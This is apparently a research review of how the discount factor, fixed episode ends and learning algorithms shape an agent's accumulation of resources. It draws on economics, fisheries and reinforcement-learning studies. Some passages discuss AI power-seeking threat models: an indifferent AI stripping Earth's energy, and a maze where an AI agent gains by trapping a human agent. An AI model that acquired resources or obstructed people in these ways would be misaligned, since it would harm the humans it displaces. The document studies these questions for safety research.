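If the problem has no end and savings can grow without limit, an agent with γ(1+g) above 1 has no optimal policy. Waiting one more step before spending always increases the return, but an agent that always waits never spends and gets no reward. With a fixed end date, there is an optimal policy, which is to save everything until the last step and spend it all then.

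Suppose an agent starts a 100-step episode with one coin, has no other income, and earns 5% per step. With γ = 0.94, it spends the coin immediately. With γ = 0.96, it holds about 125 coins by the last step. Raising γ to 0.99 changes nothing. An experiment that varied γ in this environment could show a large effect or none, depending on whether its values lay on both sides of 0.952.

### Saving with diminishing returns

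Optimal saving responds more smoothly to γ if each extra coin spent adds less reward than the one before. The standard growth model in economics has this property. At each step, an agent with capital k produces output k^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. The agent spends part of the output and saves the rest as capital for the next step. In the simplest version, production uses up all the old capital. The reward is the logarithm of the amount spent, so every doubling of spending adds the same reward.

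The optimal policy is to save a constant share of output, αγ. Suppose output is y and the agent saves a share s. Moving a tiny amount ε from spending to saving lowers the current reward by ε/((1−s)y). It also raises the next step's capital by the fraction ε/(sy), which raises the next step's output by the fraction αε/(sy). If the agent spends the extra output when it arrives, the reward at that step rises by αε/(s(1−s)y), which is multiplied by γ because it comes one step later. At the best value of s, the loss equals the discounted gain, so s = αγ.

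Shi (2022), in *Learning from zero*, gives the same rule for a version with random shocks to output. Shi sets α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, so the agent saves 39.6% of its output.

Capital usually lasts longer than one step. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model*, an online economics lecture, uses a version in which only 2% of capital wears out per step and α is 0.33. In both versions, the agent builds up capital until the extra output from one more unit falls to (1−γ)/γ plus the fraction of capital that wears out per step. QuantEcon calculates a long-run capital stock of about 9.6 at γ = 0.95, and the same formula gives the stock at other discount factors:

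| γ | Share of output saved, all capital wears out | Long-run capital, all wears out | Long-run capital, 2% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.182 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.199 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.214 | 35.7 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 65.6 |

The two capital columns use different values of α, so only how fast they rise with γ is worth comparing. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the capital stock grows by 17% if all capital wears out at each step, and ninefold if only 2% does. In the first case, the extra output needed to justify one more unit of capital falls only from 1.11 to 1.01, because the agent has to replace the whole unit at every step regardless of γ. In the second, it falls from 0.131 to 0.030, because most of the 0.131 compensates for waiting, and that part shrinks as γ rises.

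A high γ increases accumulation most when resources last. An agent gathering food that spoils overnight would behave almost identically at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, but an agent building factories might build more at γ = 0.99.

Accumulation also has a limit in this model, even for an extremely patient agent. As γ approaches 1, the capital stock approaches the level that allows the most spending per step in the long run. Any capital beyond that level would take more to maintain than it produced. The limit is therefore finite, though it might be large. To argue that far-sighted agents would accumulate without limit, we have to assume that returns diminish slowly or not at all.

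### How saving changes near a fixed end

If the episode terminates at a fixed step, the agent saves nothing at that step, because anything it saves is lost. One step earlier, it chooses s to maximize ln(1−s) + αγ ln(s), which gives s = αγ/(1+αγ). Working backwards in the same way, the share saved with n steps remaining is αγ/(1 + αγ − the share saved with n−1 remaining). For α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the shares are:

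| Steps remaining after the present one | Share of output saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.394 |
| No fixed end | 0.396 |

With five steps remaining, the agent saves almost as much as it would if the task never ended. Over a whole episode, it saves an average share of 0.28 when episodes last five steps, 0.34 when they last ten and 0.39 when they last 100. Going from 100 to 200 steps raises the average by less than 0.003. Episode length therefore has a large effect when it is close to the payback time and very little when it is much longer.

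Economists call this pattern the *turnpike property*. The name comes from a 1958 book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, who compared a growing economy to a driver on a long trip. It is worth going a little out of the way to reach the turnpike, staying on it for most of the trip, and leaving it only near the destination. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) defines the property by how long an optimal path stays away from the best steady state. For any chosen distance from the steady state, the total time the path spends further away than that must stay below a limit that does not depend on the length of the problem or on where the path starts.

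Their first example is a fishery that can sustain a fish density of at most 5. They solve it for three combinations of starting density and time limit, and in each case the density moves to 2.75 and stays there until near the end. The best fishing rate is always either zero, the rate that keeps the density constant, or the maximum. A manager who starts with few fish should wait for the population to recover, then catch just enough to keep it steady, and finally fish as fast as possible, because fish left in the water at the end are worth nothing.

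QuantEcon finds the same three phases with durable capital. Starting with a third of the long-run stock, the planner builds capital up, keeps it near the long-run level, then runs it down to zero by the end. The longer the problem lasts, the closer capital gets to that level and the longer it stays near it.

A fixed end therefore does not prevent accumulation in a long episode. An agent with T = 1,000 might build up nearly the same stock as one with no deadline and hold it for most of the episode. An experimenter who recorded only the agents' final holdings might wrongly conclude that they had never accumulated anything.

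These results describe optimal paths, and trained agents are at best nearly optimal. Faulwasser and Grüne write that many of the results carry over to discounted problems with discrete steps. But according to *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021), near-optimal paths in discounted problems are guaranteed to stay close to the steady state only for a limited number of steps at the start. The more steps the guarantee covers, the closer to optimal the path may have to be.

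Late mistakes barely reduce the return when the agent discounts. At γ = 0.9, an agent could waste its entire stock after the hundredth step and still have an almost perfect return. So if an agent trained at a low γ behaves oddly late in a long episode, that behavior may be weak evidence of what it learned to do with resources.

### The fork with a fixed end

The fork between one permanent state and a choice of several allows a direct comparison between discounting and a fixed end date. As before, the second branch passes through d intermediate states before reaching a choice of n permanent ones. This time the agent does not discount, and the episode ends T steps after the branches start to differ.

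If T is greater than d, the agent spends a fraction d/T of that time in the intermediate states and the rest in the best of the n permanent states. The argument used for the discounted fork then gives:

P(second branch is optimal) = 1/2 + (1 − d/T) × (n/(n+1) − 1/2)

If T is d or less, the agent never reaches those permanent states, and the probability is 1/2.

To compare the two settings fairly, we can choose the γ whose effective horizon equals T, which is 1 − 1/T. With ten intermediate states and three permanent ones, the probabilities are:

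| T | Fixed end, no discounting | No end, γ = 1 − 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.587 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.725 | 0.726 |

At T = 100, the choice of setting hardly matters. At T = 10, the fixed end completely removes the preference for more options because it removes the distant payoff. The discounted agent keeps about a third of the preference it would have at γ = 1, since discounting only makes that payoff count for less.

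This difference is larger if payoffs can be large. At γ = 0.5, the effective horizon is two steps, but a payoff of 2,000 that arrives ten steps from now is still worth about 2, so an agent should give up 1 unit of reward now to get it. If the episode ends before the tenth step, no payoff at that step is large enough to justify the sacrifice, because the agent never receives it. A low γ is therefore an unreliable way to stop an agent from pursuing an extremely valuable resource, and ending the episode works only if the agent cannot postpone the end.

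### When reward comes only at the end

In some tasks, γ has no effect on which policy is best. Suppose a trading agent gets a single reward, equal to its final balance, at the last step of a 100-step episode. Its expected return is γ⁹⁹ times its expected final balance. Since γ⁹⁹ is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest expected balance is optimal at every γ above 0, and an agent with γ = 0.5 should accumulate as much as one with γ = 0.99.

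Learning might still be much harder at γ = 0.5, where γ⁹⁹ is about 10⁻³⁰. If agents with a low γ made less money in this task, the cause would have to be how they learned, since the optimal policy is the same.

Rewarding an agent for its profit at each step is equivalent to rewarding it for its final balance only at γ = 1, where the undiscounted profits add up to the change in its balance. For example, suppose an investment loses 10 now and gains 11 ten steps later. An agent rewarded for its final balance should make this investment at any γ above 0. An agent rewarded for each step's profit should make it only if 11γ¹⁰ exceeds 10, which requires γ above about 0.9905. Designers who switch from a final reward to step-by-step rewards, perhaps to make learning easier, can therefore unintentionally make an agent less willing to invest.

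γ also matters again if the agent can choose when to finish. Suppose that it could stop now or spend 20 more steps increasing its final balance by 10%. If its only reward comes when it stops, continuing is worthwhile when γ²⁰ is above 1/1.1, so γ must be above about 0.995.

### A resource theorem with no time pressure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a result about resources themselves. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at each step. Some actions require certain resources, and some produce new ones. Holding more resources never removes an action, so the model already includes the assumption about resources that we had to add to the power-seeking theorems.

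A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that may need to borrow resources but returns them all and produces some new ones. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later collect more energy than was used to make them. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no borrowed resources.

The theorems are about a region whose condition does not matter to the agent. If the region contains a cheap lunch that the agent can fit into some optimal plan, at least one optimal plan takes resources there. This result is weak because other optimal plans might leave the region alone. The stronger theorem also assumes that the new resources let the agent reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than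 the most the agent could lose in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent does not care about. Even in the regions it cares about, the agent turns almost every 0 into a 1 or burns it.

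Their assumptions about time make accumulation unusually attractive. The agent does not discount, only the final state of the universe counts, and the agent can take any number of steps before it chooses to halt. It therefore never has to give up present reward to accumulate, and a cheap lunch that takes a million steps is as good as one that takes three. Under the payback rule, any investment that eventually pays back is worth making.

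A fixed end date limits how much energy is worth collecting. Suppose the agent cares about one region with eight 0s and can burn eight bits for energy in another region it does not care about. It needs one step to get its first unit of energy, and can then change at most one bit per step in the region it cares about. With enough time, it can use all eight units. If the universe stops after five steps, it can change at most four 0s, so burning more than four bits would gain it nothing.

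Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI system indifferent to humans would be unlikely to leave them alone, because Earth's surface is so rich in energy that stripping it would probably be worthwhile. With a discount factor or a deadline, delay would make stripping it less worthwhile, so the system's choice would depend on how quickly it could extract the energy. They also caution that the agent in their model always finds the best plan, so the model may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm will find.

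### When patience means taking less

When a resource renews itself, a more patient agent may take less of it. Suppose a pond holds at most 100 fish, and any fish left in it increase by 25% before the next step, up to this limit. The agent gets 1 unit of reward for each fish it catches.

The agent can catch all 100 fish now and get nothing afterwards, or it can catch 20 at every step forever, since the remaining 80 grow back to 100. The second plan is worth 20/(1−γ), which exceeds 100 when γ is above 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.7 should therefore empty the pond, while an agent with γ = 0.9 should take only 20 fish per step. The threshold is again 1/(1+g), with g = 0.25, because the fish left in the pond increase by 25% per step, like savings earning interest.

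The review *Fishery Economics* describes leaving fish to grow as investing in the stock and depleting it as disinvestment. In that sense, patience still leads to accumulation, but the accumulated stock is in the pond. Different measurements would give opposite results:

| Measurement | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish caught at the first step | 100 | 20 |
| Fish left after the first catch | 0 | 80 |
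| Fish caught in 50 steps, with no fixed end | 100 | 1,000 |

If the episode terminates after 50 steps, the patient agent should catch 20 fish at each of the first 49 steps and all 100 at the last. The fixed end causes this agent to take more at the last step, whereas in the machine example it caused the agent to stop buying.

Restraint also depends on the agent having the pond to itself. If another agent will catch whatever it leaves, it gains nothing by leaving 80 fish, so even a very patient agent should take all 100 immediately.

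How much γ matters depends on how fast the stock grows. In *Discount Factors and Risk Aversion in Managing Random Fish Populations*, Mendelssohn (1982) notes the standard result that if a population grows more slowly than the discount rate, the optimal policy is to fish it to extinction. He then calculates optimal policies for seven discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99, using a model of salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, with random variation from year to year.

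The policies for γ = 0.70 and γ = 0.99 were almost the same. At 50 of the 100 population sizes calculated, the best number of fish to leave for spawning was identical, and at the other 50 it differed by the smallest amount the calculation allowed. The lower γ led to slightly smaller populations in the long run, as the pond example suggests, but the distribution of catches hardly changed.

At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 years, yet Mendelssohn found that the optimal policy stopped changing once the manager planned three to five years ahead. When the salmon population is small, each fish left to spawn produces about four returning fish in the model's next period. Even at γ = 0.70, those four are worth almost three fish today, so leaving some to spawn is worthwhile at every discount factor in the calculation.

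## How learning algorithms treat the discount factor and the end of an episode

The thresholds for buying a machine or depositing a coin describe how optimal agents behave. A learning agent has to estimate how much reward follows from each state, and its behaviour depends on how the algorithm makes those estimates. Depending on how the algorithm treats an episode's last step, a time limit can act as a hard deadline or have almost no effect. The discount factor γ affects both what the agent is learning to do and how well it learns.

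### Updating a value estimate

Many algorithms keep a *value estimate* V(s), the agent's current guess at the return from state s. After each step, the algorithm computes a target and moves V(s) part of the way towards it. If r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state, the targets are:

| Type of step | Target for V(s) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) |

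*Bootstrapping* means using V(s′) in place of reward that the agent has not yet observed. The algorithm leaves out V(s′) when an episode terminates, because no reward follows, and keeps it when an episode is truncated.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. If the task never ends, the discounted return is 100, so the value estimate V should settle at 100. The target for the last step before a reset is 1 if the code treats the reset as a termination, and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it bootstraps.

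The agent can learn the value of 100 from short episodes. If V starts at 0 and each update replaces it with the target, V becomes 1, then 1.99, then 2.97. It passes 50 after 69 updates and 99 after 459. Those updates can come from many episodes, so an agent that never experiences more than five steps in a row can still learn a value that includes rewards hundreds of steps ahead.

The same time limit can therefore produce a short-sighted or a far-sighted agent, depending on how the algorithm treats it. In an eight-step episode, the machine that costs 10 and produces 1 unit of reward per step can return at most 8, so the agent should never buy it if the algorithm treats the time limit as a termination. If the algorithm bootstraps at the time limit instead, the estimated value of owning the machine approaches 100 at γ = 0.99, and the agent should buy it even though it never earns back its price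 within an episode.

Bootstrapping works only if V(s′) is accurate. Suppose the coin agent's episode is truncated after ten steps, just before it can spend the two coins from the bank. The last target is γ times the estimated value of holding two coins. If every episode starts with one coin, the agent never acts with two, so in a simple table of estimates, the value for that state is never updated. If its initial value is 0, the agent learns that depositing is worthless, just as it would with a termination.

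If some episodes start with two coins instead, the agent learns that two coins are worth 2. Repeated updates then carry this value back to step 0, where the estimated value of depositing becomes 2γ¹⁰, or about 1.81. So the choice of starting states can determine whether an agent learns to save.

### Time limits the agent can and cannot observe

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two purposes of a time limit. If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should observe how much time remains, which they call *time-awareness*. If the limit only gives the agent varied experience during training, they argue that the algorithm should bootstrap when time runs out, which they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Control theorists had long included time in the state for problems with a deadline, but Pardo and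 colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked this practice.

They illustrate the difference with a grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and every episode lasts at most three steps. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99:

| Treatment of the three-step limit | Learned behaviour | Value of a cell four moves from the larger goal and further from the smaller one |
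|---|---|---|
| Termination, time remaining visible | Goes to the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put | 0 |
| Termination, time remaining hidden | Always heads for the closest goal, even without enough time | about 12 |
| Bootstrapping | Always heads for the most rewarding goal | about 45 |

The values in the last column follow from the update rules. No agent can reach the larger goal from four moves away within three steps, so the correct value is 0 if the limit is real and about 45 if it is not. The estimate of 12 is wrong in both cases because the agent cannot distinguish a state with three steps left from the same state with one step left. Its updates bootstrap two times out of three and assign the next state a value of zero the rest of the time.

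A hidden time limit of this kind works like extra discounting. If the limit is equally likely to strike in every state, an agent that cannot see the clock faces an apparent 1/T chance of termination per step. Its effective discount factor is then γ(1 − 1/T) rather than γ. For a 1,000-step limit, this gives:

| γ | Intended effective horizon | Effective horizon with a hidden 1,000-step termination |
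|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 |

Mislabelling the time limit hardly matters at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.9999 it removes nine-tenths of the intended horizon. An experimenter who raised γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 in this setting would expect the horizon to grow tenfold, but it would less than double.

The apparent chance of termination also depends on what the agent does. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that never leaves its starting state sees a 1/T chance of termination there, while one that always leaves at once sees none. In a task where agents accumulate coins, large hoards would tend to occur late in the episode, when the limit is close. A hidden limit could therefore lower the estimated value of large hoards more than that of small ones. The number of coins would also roughly indicate to the agent how much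 time has passed, as the distance travelled does in running tasks.

Agents can't solve some problems well unless they know how much time is left. In the Last Moment problem, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 at every remaining step. The best policy is to jump at the last step. A time-aware agent can learn this, but an agent that doesn't know the remaining time can do no better than never jumping.

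In another task, a driver behind a queue of cars has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Waiting gives a 50% chance of moving up one place, while overtaking gives an 80% chance but also a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents that couldn't observe the time left each learned a fixed mix of waiting and overtaking, and the mix depended on the random seed.

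### What happened in simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. The clock improved performance on several tasks, most clearly at γ = 1, where agents without one often failed badly. At γ = 0.99, agents without a clock often performed as well as those with one at first, but then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often and so received contradictory targets more often.

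One task used a one-legged hopping robot and a limit of 300 steps. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained extra distance, and the fall came too late to reduce its reward. The behavior is a learned version of using up a stock before a deadline. The agent that could not observe the time did not learn this, and at γ = 1 it learned to stand still and collect a small bonus for staying upright.

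With partial-episode bootstrapping, episode length can constrain an agent's behaviour only weakly. An agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In another task, the agent had to push a cube to a target, after which a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than one trained with standard PPO.

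In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that the same change significantly improved performance with a different algorithm, TD3. The gains were largest for a four-legged robot and a running "half-cheetah", which reach the time limit more readily than robots that fall over.

Wrong targets do further damage when an algorithm reuses old experience. As the agent's behaviour changes, it runs out of time in different places, so old records of time-outs become misleading. On a grid task with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that performance fell quickly as the store of old experience grew. When the agent bootstrapped at the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

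### How software records the end

OpenAI Gym, the library that Pardo and colleagues used, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports them as two signals, for the reason Towers and colleagues illustrate with their car race. Gymnasium's standard time-limit tool signals truncation, but the learning algorithm still has to use that signal correctly.

Zehnder (2026) explains in *rl-triton* that algorithms usually store experience in long rows that may contain several episodes. After a truncation, the next entry in the row belongs to the start of a new episode, so to handle the truncation correctly, the algorithm needs a separately supplied value for the state where the old episode stopped.

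If the code used the next entry by mistake, an agent that finished with 100 coins would bootstrap from the value of starting a new episode with one coin. With a fixed T, this would add the same amount to the return however many coins the agent had saved, so leftover coins would be worthless, as they are at a termination. An experimenter could then believe that agents were learning without a deadline when the code had imposed a deadline.

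Some current software does not distinguish termination from truncation. Zehnder compared his code with the equivalent part of PufferLib, a library for very fast training, and found that PufferLib's version had a single "done" signal and no way to supply a value after a truncation. To determine what horizon an experiment used, readers therefore need to know the episode length T, which targets the algorithm computed at T, and whether the agent could observe the time.

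### Shorter horizons inside the algorithm

Even with correct targets, other settings limit how far back an algorithm can directly credit a reward to the actions that led to it. PPO usually relies on *generalized advantage estimation*, which judges an action by the prediction errors that follow it. The error at each step is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which the result was better than V predicted. The method multiplies each error by γλ for every step of delay, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and then adds the errors up.

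With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, γλ is 0.9405, so the weights cover about 17 steps rather than 100. A prediction error 100 steps after an action gets about 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 37% if λ were 1. If V were exact, λ would not change the average estimate. But V is poor early in training, and an investment that pays off after 100 steps gets almost no direct credit. The agent has to learn that owning the asset is valuable before it can learn that buying it is worthwhile.

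Raising γ does little to lengthen this window. Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 multiplies the effective horizon of the agent's objective by ten, but at λ = 0.95 it extends the window for direct credit only from about 17 steps to 20.

Rollout length has a similar effect. An algorithm such as PPO alternates between collecting a window of experience and running an update. Zehnder gives 128 steps as a standard window, and systems that run thousands of simulations in parallel may use as few as eight. When a window ends mid-episode, the algorithm should bootstrap from the value function V. But if a machine takes 500 steps to earn back its price, no 128-step window contains both the purchase and the break-even point, so the algorithm can connect the two only through V.

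Agents that plan with a learned model of their environment have another horizon, the number of steps they simulate before acting. According to *HaM-World* (2026), the standard setting is three steps for TD-MPC2, while DreamerV3 trains on imagined sequences of 15. *HaM-World* also tested its own planner on the same trained network, changing only the planning horizon. The best horizon was between six and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, return fell by 9% to 86% on three of them because the model's prediction errors had built up.

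### The discount factor as a learning setting

Dewanto and Gallagher separate tasks where γ describes something real, such as a constant risk of shutdown, from tasks where designers add it to make learning easier. They call the added γ "artificial" because it belongs to the solution method rather than the task. Many benchmarks use an artificial γ, since researchers train agents on discounted reward and then score them on the undiscounted total.

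A higher γ makes learning harder partly because it makes returns noisier. Suppose the agent also receives an unrelated random reward with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, forever. The standard deviation of the return is then 1/√(1−γ²), which is about 7 at γ = 0.99 and 22 at γ = 0.999. The coin agent's advantage from depositing rather than spending rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. For this difference to reach two standard errors, an agent that compared average returns would need to try each option about 610 times at γ = 0.99 and about 4,200 times at γ = 0.999.

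The machine's net value, by contrast, rises from 89 to 989, faster than the noise does. So a higher γ might make it harder to learn about a resource that gives a reward once and easier to learn about one that gives rewards indefinitely.

Bootstrapping avoids much of this noise but can be slow at a high γ. In the example with a reward of 1 per step, each update removes a fraction 1−γ of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 updates at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. In a small navigation task studied by Dewanto and Gallagher, the best long-run policy is optimal for γ above about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ learned worse policies, and agents with a much higher γ took longer to learn the best one.

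### Why a lower discount factor can help

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why an agent with little data can do better by planning with a lower γ than the one used to score it. The lower γ helps it avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. They fix the reward function and count the policies that could be optimal in some environment. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state qualifies. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and with ten states and two actions it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent that plans with a higher γ therefore has more policies to choose from, and more chances to pick one that only looks good in a small sample.

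They then generated 1,000 random environments of this size and scored policies at γ = 0.99. When agents planned from five to 50 short sequences of experience, the best γ for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern when they varied the search depth of a planning algorithm that used an accurate simulator. An intermediate depth was best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulated sequences.

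Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more exact account for algorithms that use bootstrapped targets. *Regularization* means adding a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. They prove that learning with a low discount factor γ is equivalent to learning with a higher one, γₑ, plus a penalty on the square of V(s). The proof rewrites the surprise in each update:

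r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)]

The last term inside the brackets pulls V(s) towards zero. The other changes only rescale the rewards and the size of each update. For γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the pull is 10% of V(s).

In experiments on random grids, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved through the environment so slowly that a short sample was unrepresentative. On simulated robots, a γ of about 0.99 was best after 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values were generally better with less experience. An agent learning to accumulate would probably rarely see large hoards at first, so its data would cover the states unevenly, and a lower γ might help it less than it did on the grids.

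A low γ can also make learning fail. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) built a chain of 50 states in which going left is optimal at every γ. They updated every state and action in turn to rule out poor exploration as the cause. The agent learned to go left at every γ when it had a separate estimate for each state. When neighbouring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed below a certain γ, and more sharing raised that threshold.

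Van Seijen and colleagues argue that learning fails at low discount factors because the scale of values varies too much along the chain. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ from 49 steps away, so a network with similar-sized errors everywhere can be accurate near the reward but useless far from it. They also tested whether distant rewards were simply too small to learn from by multiplying all rewards by 100, which made no significant difference. When they changed the algorithm to learn on a logarithmic scale, it found the optimal policy at low discount factors too.

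They also tuned both versions on six Atari games. The best γ was 0.99 for the standard algorithm, DQN, and 0.96 for the logarithmic one. The games and the scoring were the same, so the best γ depended partly on the algorithm.

### Learning without a discount factor

In a continuing task, an agent can learn to maximize average reward per step instead of discounted return. The usual target for V(s) is r − r̄ + V(s′), where r̄ is a running estimate of the average reward. V then measures how much better or worse a state is than average and can stay finite without discounting.

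Dewanto and Gallagher favour this approach for tasks where the agent keeps returning to every state. It removes the need to tune γ, and it matches the undiscounted scores that researchers usually report. But the simplest methods for finding optimal values may fail to converge without discounting. One-off costs also do not affect the average, so an agent that maximizes it should buy a machine that produces 1 unit per step forever at any finite price it can pay. The payback rule therefore no longer limits accumulation.

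An average-reward agent still has an effective planning horizon, although no discount factor sets it. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) bounds the error from planning only a limited number of steps ahead. Beyond an initial depth, the bound is multiplied by 1−β for every m extra steps, where β is a coefficient that takes the place of 1−γ. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore roughly proportional to m/β.

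### Changed objective or changed competence

If agents trained at a higher γ accumulate more, the higher γ may have changed their objective by making accumulation worthwhile. Alternatively, accumulation may have been worthwhile at the lower γ too, and the agents became more competent at it because the higher γ made it easier to learn.

In the chain of 50 states, the optimal policy is the same at every γ, but agents with a low γ failed to reach the distant reward, so γ clearly changed their competence. The trading agent rewarded only for its final balance could fail in the same way at γ = 0.5, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it was impatient.

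Differences in competence can also produce results contrary to the prediction. The hopping robot that stood still at γ = 1 could look as if a longer horizon had made it more cautious, but Pardo and colleagues attribute its unstable training to the hidden time limit. Similarly, the coin agent has slightly more reason to save at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.99, but noise could prevent it from learning to do so. Accumulation might then rise with γ at first and fall at higher values, even in an environment where optimal accumulation never falls as γ increases.

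Amit and colleagues proved that a short-sighted objective and a far-sighted one with a penalty on large values can produce the same sequence of updates, so inspecting the algorithm does not always show which explanation is right. Researchers can tell the explanations apart more easily in an environment small enough to solve exactly, because they can compare each agent with the optimal policy for its own γ. An agent with γ = 0.9 that declines the machine costing 10 is acting optimally, but one with γ = 0.95 that declines it in a task with no fixed end has not learned the optimal policy.

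## Experiments that varied the discount factor and measured acquisitive behaviour

Researchers have varied the discount factor γ in mazes, in games between competing agents and in foraging tasks. In some of these experiments, a higher γ made agents compete more for a resource. In others, it led them to take less from each source or made them worse at collecting reward. None of these agents could build up a stock, and researchers kept γ fixed in the studies where agents could save.

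### POWER in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied how γ affects POWER, the average optimal value obtainable from a state, in grid mazes small enough to solve exactly. The results therefore describe optimal agents rather than ones that learned by trial and error. They gave each cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1 and averaged over many such reward functions. The cells with the most POWER were junctions all over the maze at γ = 0.01 and a few cells near the centre at γ = 0.99.

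We can check both ends of this range by hand. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward counts, so POWER is the average reward of the best cell within one step, including the agent's current cell. The best of m uniform draws averages m/(m+1), which gives 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three corridors meet. When γ is close to 1, walking time hardly matters, so an agent starting anywhere can get almost the full value of the best of the maze's 31 cells. POWER then approaches 31/32, or about 0.97, in every cell.

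At γ = 0.99, the central cells therefore have only slightly more POWER than the others. Neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at that discount factor, whereas near γ = 0 a dead end has about 0.08 less POWER than the corridor cell beside it.

POWER never falls as γ rises in this maze. The agent can stay in any cell, so it can always earn at least its present reward per step in the future, and giving later steps more weight cannot lower the average. POWER can fall in other environments, such as the two-room example from Turner and colleagues, where the forced returns in the left room make one state's POWER fall as γ rises.

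The maps show how useful each cell would be to an agent whose goal is still unknown, not where agents go. Once an agent has a reward function and a γ close to 1, it walks to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. That cell is equally likely to be any of the 31, so optimal agents do not gather in the centre. The maze also contains nothing to collect or store.

### Two agents in the same maze

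Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze: H, which represents a human, and A, which represents a powerful AI system. H finds its best policy first and never changes it. A then learns its best response to that policy. The two agents' rewards are independent, so neither gains directly from the other's success or failure.

They calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 combinations of positions, then the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

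| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Raising γ reduced the conflict between the agents when they could pass through each other. When they could not, the correlation between their POWER was the same at both discount factors, but for different reasons. At γ = 0.1, both agents had less POWER when they stood next to each other, because each limited the other's next move. Their shared interest in keeping apart made the correlation less negative than it would have been if they could pass through each other.

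At γ = 0.99, A has the most POWER when it is close enough to trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H has much less POWER in those positions. A gets no reward for trapping H, so the advantage presumably comes from keeping H out of cells that A might want to use. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they call the observation anecdotal and did not publish the data.

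The setup favours A, because H never adapts to A's behaviour. Both agents also had the same γ in each calculation, so we cannot tell whether A's far-sightedness or H's made the difference. Still, the results are relevant to one part of Turner and colleagues' conjecture, that far-sighted agents will leave others worse off. In this maze, a higher γ gave A a reason to obstruct H only when the rules made obstruction possible.

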